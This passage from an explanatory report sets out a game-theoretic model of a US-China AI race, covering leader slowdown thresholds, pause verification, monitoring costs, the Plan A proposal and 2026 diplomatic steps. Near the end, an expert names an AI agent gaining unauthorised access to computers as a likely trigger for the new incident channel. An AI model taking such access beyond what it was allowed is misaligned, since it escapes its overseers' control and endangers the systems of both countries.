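In the full model, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full pace at the same date and capability. Because research speed scales with the square root of compute, the leader can match that pace with 1.7 percent of its usual research compute. It could cut the share of its compute used for research from 50 percent to about 0.86 percent and keep its lead. The takeoff period would then last 47 months instead of 18.

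That floor is higher than the 0.06 percent that three labs would choose under a common rule if they had no foreign rival. Gan finds that a follower would overtake a leader with that share after about 13.6 months.

The leader has much less room to slow down if the follower's own research is stronger. The table shows the same calculation for the stronger followers Gan considers, all of which start six months behind.

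| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Smallest research share that keeps the lead | Takeoff period at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (baseline) | 0.86% | 47 months |
| 27% | 3.6% | 35 months |
| 42% | 8.8% | 29 months |
| 71% | 25% | 22 months |
| 100% | 50% | 18 months |

At these shares, the leader stays ahead however long the race lasts. It could go slightly slower and still reach the end of the takeoff period first. In the second row, which is close to the earlier comparison of DeepSeek's and Google's chips, the leader could still take almost twice as long as it would at full speed.

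Gan's model may exaggerate how much a leader loses by falling behind, because it doesn't let an overtaken leader copy from the country that passed it, which a real lab would probably do.

### Why can a speed limit raise global risk?

Keeping the lead doesn't guarantee a safer outcome, because the follower can cause a catastrophe too. Gan tested several limits on the leader while the follower raced at full speed. The results start from the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a leader racing with no foreign rival.

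| Limit on the leader | Global chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause that continues safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Fixed shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Safety share raised to 25%, research share unchanged | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Researchers must use older AI models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
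| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |

If the follower is racing, the last two policies make the world less safe, even though they reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe. The ceiling lowers that chance from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68 percent.

A ceiling on monthly risk has little effect early on and slows the leader down when its AI is already very capable. This is because three-quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff comes in the last three months, when AI goes through the second half of the capability scale. The follower catches up during the delay, and two countries have highly dangerous systems instead of one.

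Fixed limits on research spread the delay over the whole takeoff, so the leader builds up safety knowledge before it reaches the most dangerous part. But these limits can be too strict. If the leader puts 0.85 percent of its compute into research instead of 5 percent, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 41 to 67 percent, nearly all of it from the follower.

The AI Futures Project has proposed that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. Gan's result doesn't rule out such a cap, but it suggests the cap could backfire if it starts to slow labs only near the end.

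### Why does a joint pause weaken with time?

A joint pause stops the follower from racing. If both countries stop capability research for 12 months and continue safety research, the global chance of catastrophe is 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps because it allows a longer pause. A 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent, and a 36-month pause to 2.3 percent.

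Either country might secretly restart its research, though. If the follower does, the leader must notice and respond before the follower reaches the level where the leader paused. In Gan's calibration, the leader has 12 months to do this at the start of the pause, and that time gets shorter even if neither country cheats.

During a pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. With compute doubling every six months, a secret programme that starts a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that starts at the beginning. Copying doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half.

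Gan combines these times with a game in which each government decides whether a deal is worth keeping. In the game, survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

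- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- One breaks out and the other doesn't respond: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for the cheater
- A country waits while its rival breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. Suppose inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond. The chance that they miss it for that long is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

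e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the response time is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the deal to each country, after paying for monitoring |
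|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the deal last until at least month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the deal from starting. If a country needed two months to restart its research after an alarm, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Even when the deal is worth keeping, racing by both countries is also stable, because neither gains by pausing alone.

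In this game, a low level of monitoring is enough to deter cheating. At the start of the pause, it would give inspectors only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time, and governments would probably want better odds. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

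An agreement to limit new chips could slow AI progress, but better algorithms would still drive it forward. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even a factor of 3 would have almost the same effect as the fourfold annual growth in compute that Gan assumes. Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research as well as on chips.

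### What does parity do to verification?

The 12-month response time applies to a follower that depends heavily on copying. A follower that is still six months behind in capability but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because the monitoring a deal needs is inversely proportional to the response time.

At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, these two countries could never start an agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start one, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

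Smaller changes also shorten cooperation. If the follower's own research ran at 27 percent of the leader's speed instead of 13 percent, cooperation would end at month 8 instead of month 18.9. At 42 percent, it would end at month 2.5. The comparison of DeepSeek's and Google's chips therefore implies a much shorter deal than Gan's headline result.

If the countries are equally capable, the response time falls to zero, because any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. An agreement can work only if a small lead isn't enough to win. Gan therefore measures how long a secret programme would need to build a decisive lead. If a decisive lead equals the progress a full-speed lab makes in the first 12 months of the takeoff period, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a decisive lead equals the first six months' progress, cooperation can't start.

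These results suggest that an agreement would be easier to verify while China is short of chips. China may also have more reason to accept one while it is behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that Beijing would benefit from a deal that enforced a tie. But the United States might not agree to a tie, and a deal that preserved its advantage would be worth less to China. In Gan's game, if the leader would get 60 percent of strategic control instead of 50, the follower has more reason to cheat, and cooperation ends at month 2.9.

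### Which results depend on the assumptions?

Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values given to survival and control, and the dates are very sensitive to them. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, cooperation would end at about month 11. If it were worth 2, cheating would bring no more benefit than cooperating, and the countries would need no monitoring.

The chances of catastrophe in the game are also much lower than in Gan's simulated race. When Gan uses the simulated risks, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible for the first 6.1 months. Cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the lower-risk case, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation ends almost immediately.

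The dates are therefore weak evidence of how long a real treaty would last. The shrinking response time is a more reliable result, because Gan calculates it from capability and compute without using the payoffs.

Another assumption is that danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner can protect the world from the other country's AI. If the follower instead keeps going and remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. In a race, it is about 99 percent with or without the ceiling on monthly risk. Gan's finding that some speed limits raise global risk therefore no longer holds, because an unrestricted race is already almost certain to end in catastrophe.

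The overtaking threshold and the shrinking response time remain, because neither depends on the level of danger. Sharing safety research becomes much more valuable. If danger continues until both countries finish, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe. If the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, the chance falls to 62 percent. If the follower instead keeps its own weaker programme but adopts half of the leader's safety advances, it falls to 47 percent.

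The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. This is questionable because, in Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader but then has nothing left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6.

If only finishing first counted, cheating by the baseline follower would no longer threaten the leader, and the follower's catch-up time wouldn't limit the agreement. Cheating by the leader would still matter, and so would parity, because a follower with equal compute could finish the whole takeoff period in about 20 months while the leader waited.

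An AI lead may also not give a country a decisive military advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which is technically demanding. But the paper warns that rival governments might fear such an advantage anyway and consider attacking to prevent it. The assumption that a lead is decisive could therefore describe how governments behave even if it is wrong about the technology.

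The overtaking threshold stays the same under all three changes because it depends only on how fast each country moves. The threshold is only as reliable as the 13 percent estimate of the follower's own research.

### Plan A and its critics

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. It is written as a scenario, but the group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They develop AI together under a shared capability limit, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

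The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, explains the main safeguards in his Astral Codex Ten article:

- Both countries control where new chips go, by sending inspectors to the few companies and factories that make them.
- They trace existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres.
- They move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can see what the chips are doing.

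Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

The five-year pause is much longer than Gan's agreement, which ends at month 18.9 in the baseline. But Gan assumes that a cheater can use all its chips, while the AI Futures Project expects auditors to account for 98.5 percent of them. It calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

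Gan's progress law implies a similar result. With 1.5 percent of the compute, the secret project would do research at 12 percent of full speed. If it never got more chips, it would need nearly 12 years to make the progress that a full-speed lab makes in the first 12 months of the takeoff period.

That calculation assumes the secret project has only the AI available at the start of the takeoff period. Plan A pauses development at a level where, in Gan's calibration, AI makes research ten times as productive. A secret project that obtained one of those models might make the same progress in about 14 months. The plan therefore depends on protecting model weights as well as counting chips. In Alexander's account, the data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying the weights over a network would take decades, and guards search people for storage drives.

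Barnett's paper gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A country also can't prove it has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore prefers an agreement that prevents anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models, including those that could automate AI research. Plan A, by contrast, calls for building such models and relies on secure data centres to control them.

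Some critics also want to restrict what researchers can publish, because a much more efficient algorithm could make a secret project with few chips dangerous. Plan A aims to slow algorithmic progress but keeps research open, partly so that outsiders can judge the risks. Secrecy is also risky, because if both governments knew the efficient algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out.

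A longer pause would allow more time for safety research, but Alexander thinks the agreement might collapse first. The START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. He also expects better chips and algorithms to make secret projects easier. For these reasons, Plan A aims to use the agreement within a decade or two.

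### Where do Washington and Beijing stand?

Amodei's essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic has committed to the first on its own. That step needn't slow American labs, so it carries little risk of losing the lead. Coordination among American labs could slow them, and Gan's threshold would limit how much they could slow down without China's participation.

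The US government has not accepted a limit on the pace of AI development. The White House Accord contains none, and Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed any global regulation that could restrain AI. He also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

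Beijing is more favourable to international rules, at least in public. In September its foreign ministry called talks with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. China did not offer to slow its own development in any of these statements.

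The two governments have started with steps much smaller than a joint pause. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after the September summit, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would meet by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents it would cover or what information the countries would share.

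In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts suggested how the two countries might use the channel. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need its own system for making AI companies report serious incidents.

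On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but doesn't specify them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue.

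Bessent described the most specific result the next day. In remarks quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI and leaves companies free to develop more capable models. Bessent also said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

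Nothing announced so far would provide the monitoring in Gan's game. An incident channel relies on countries to report their own problems, so it can't replace inspectors, who have to find programmes that a country is trying to hide. The channel could still build some of the technical contacts and trust that inspections would need. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

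Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.
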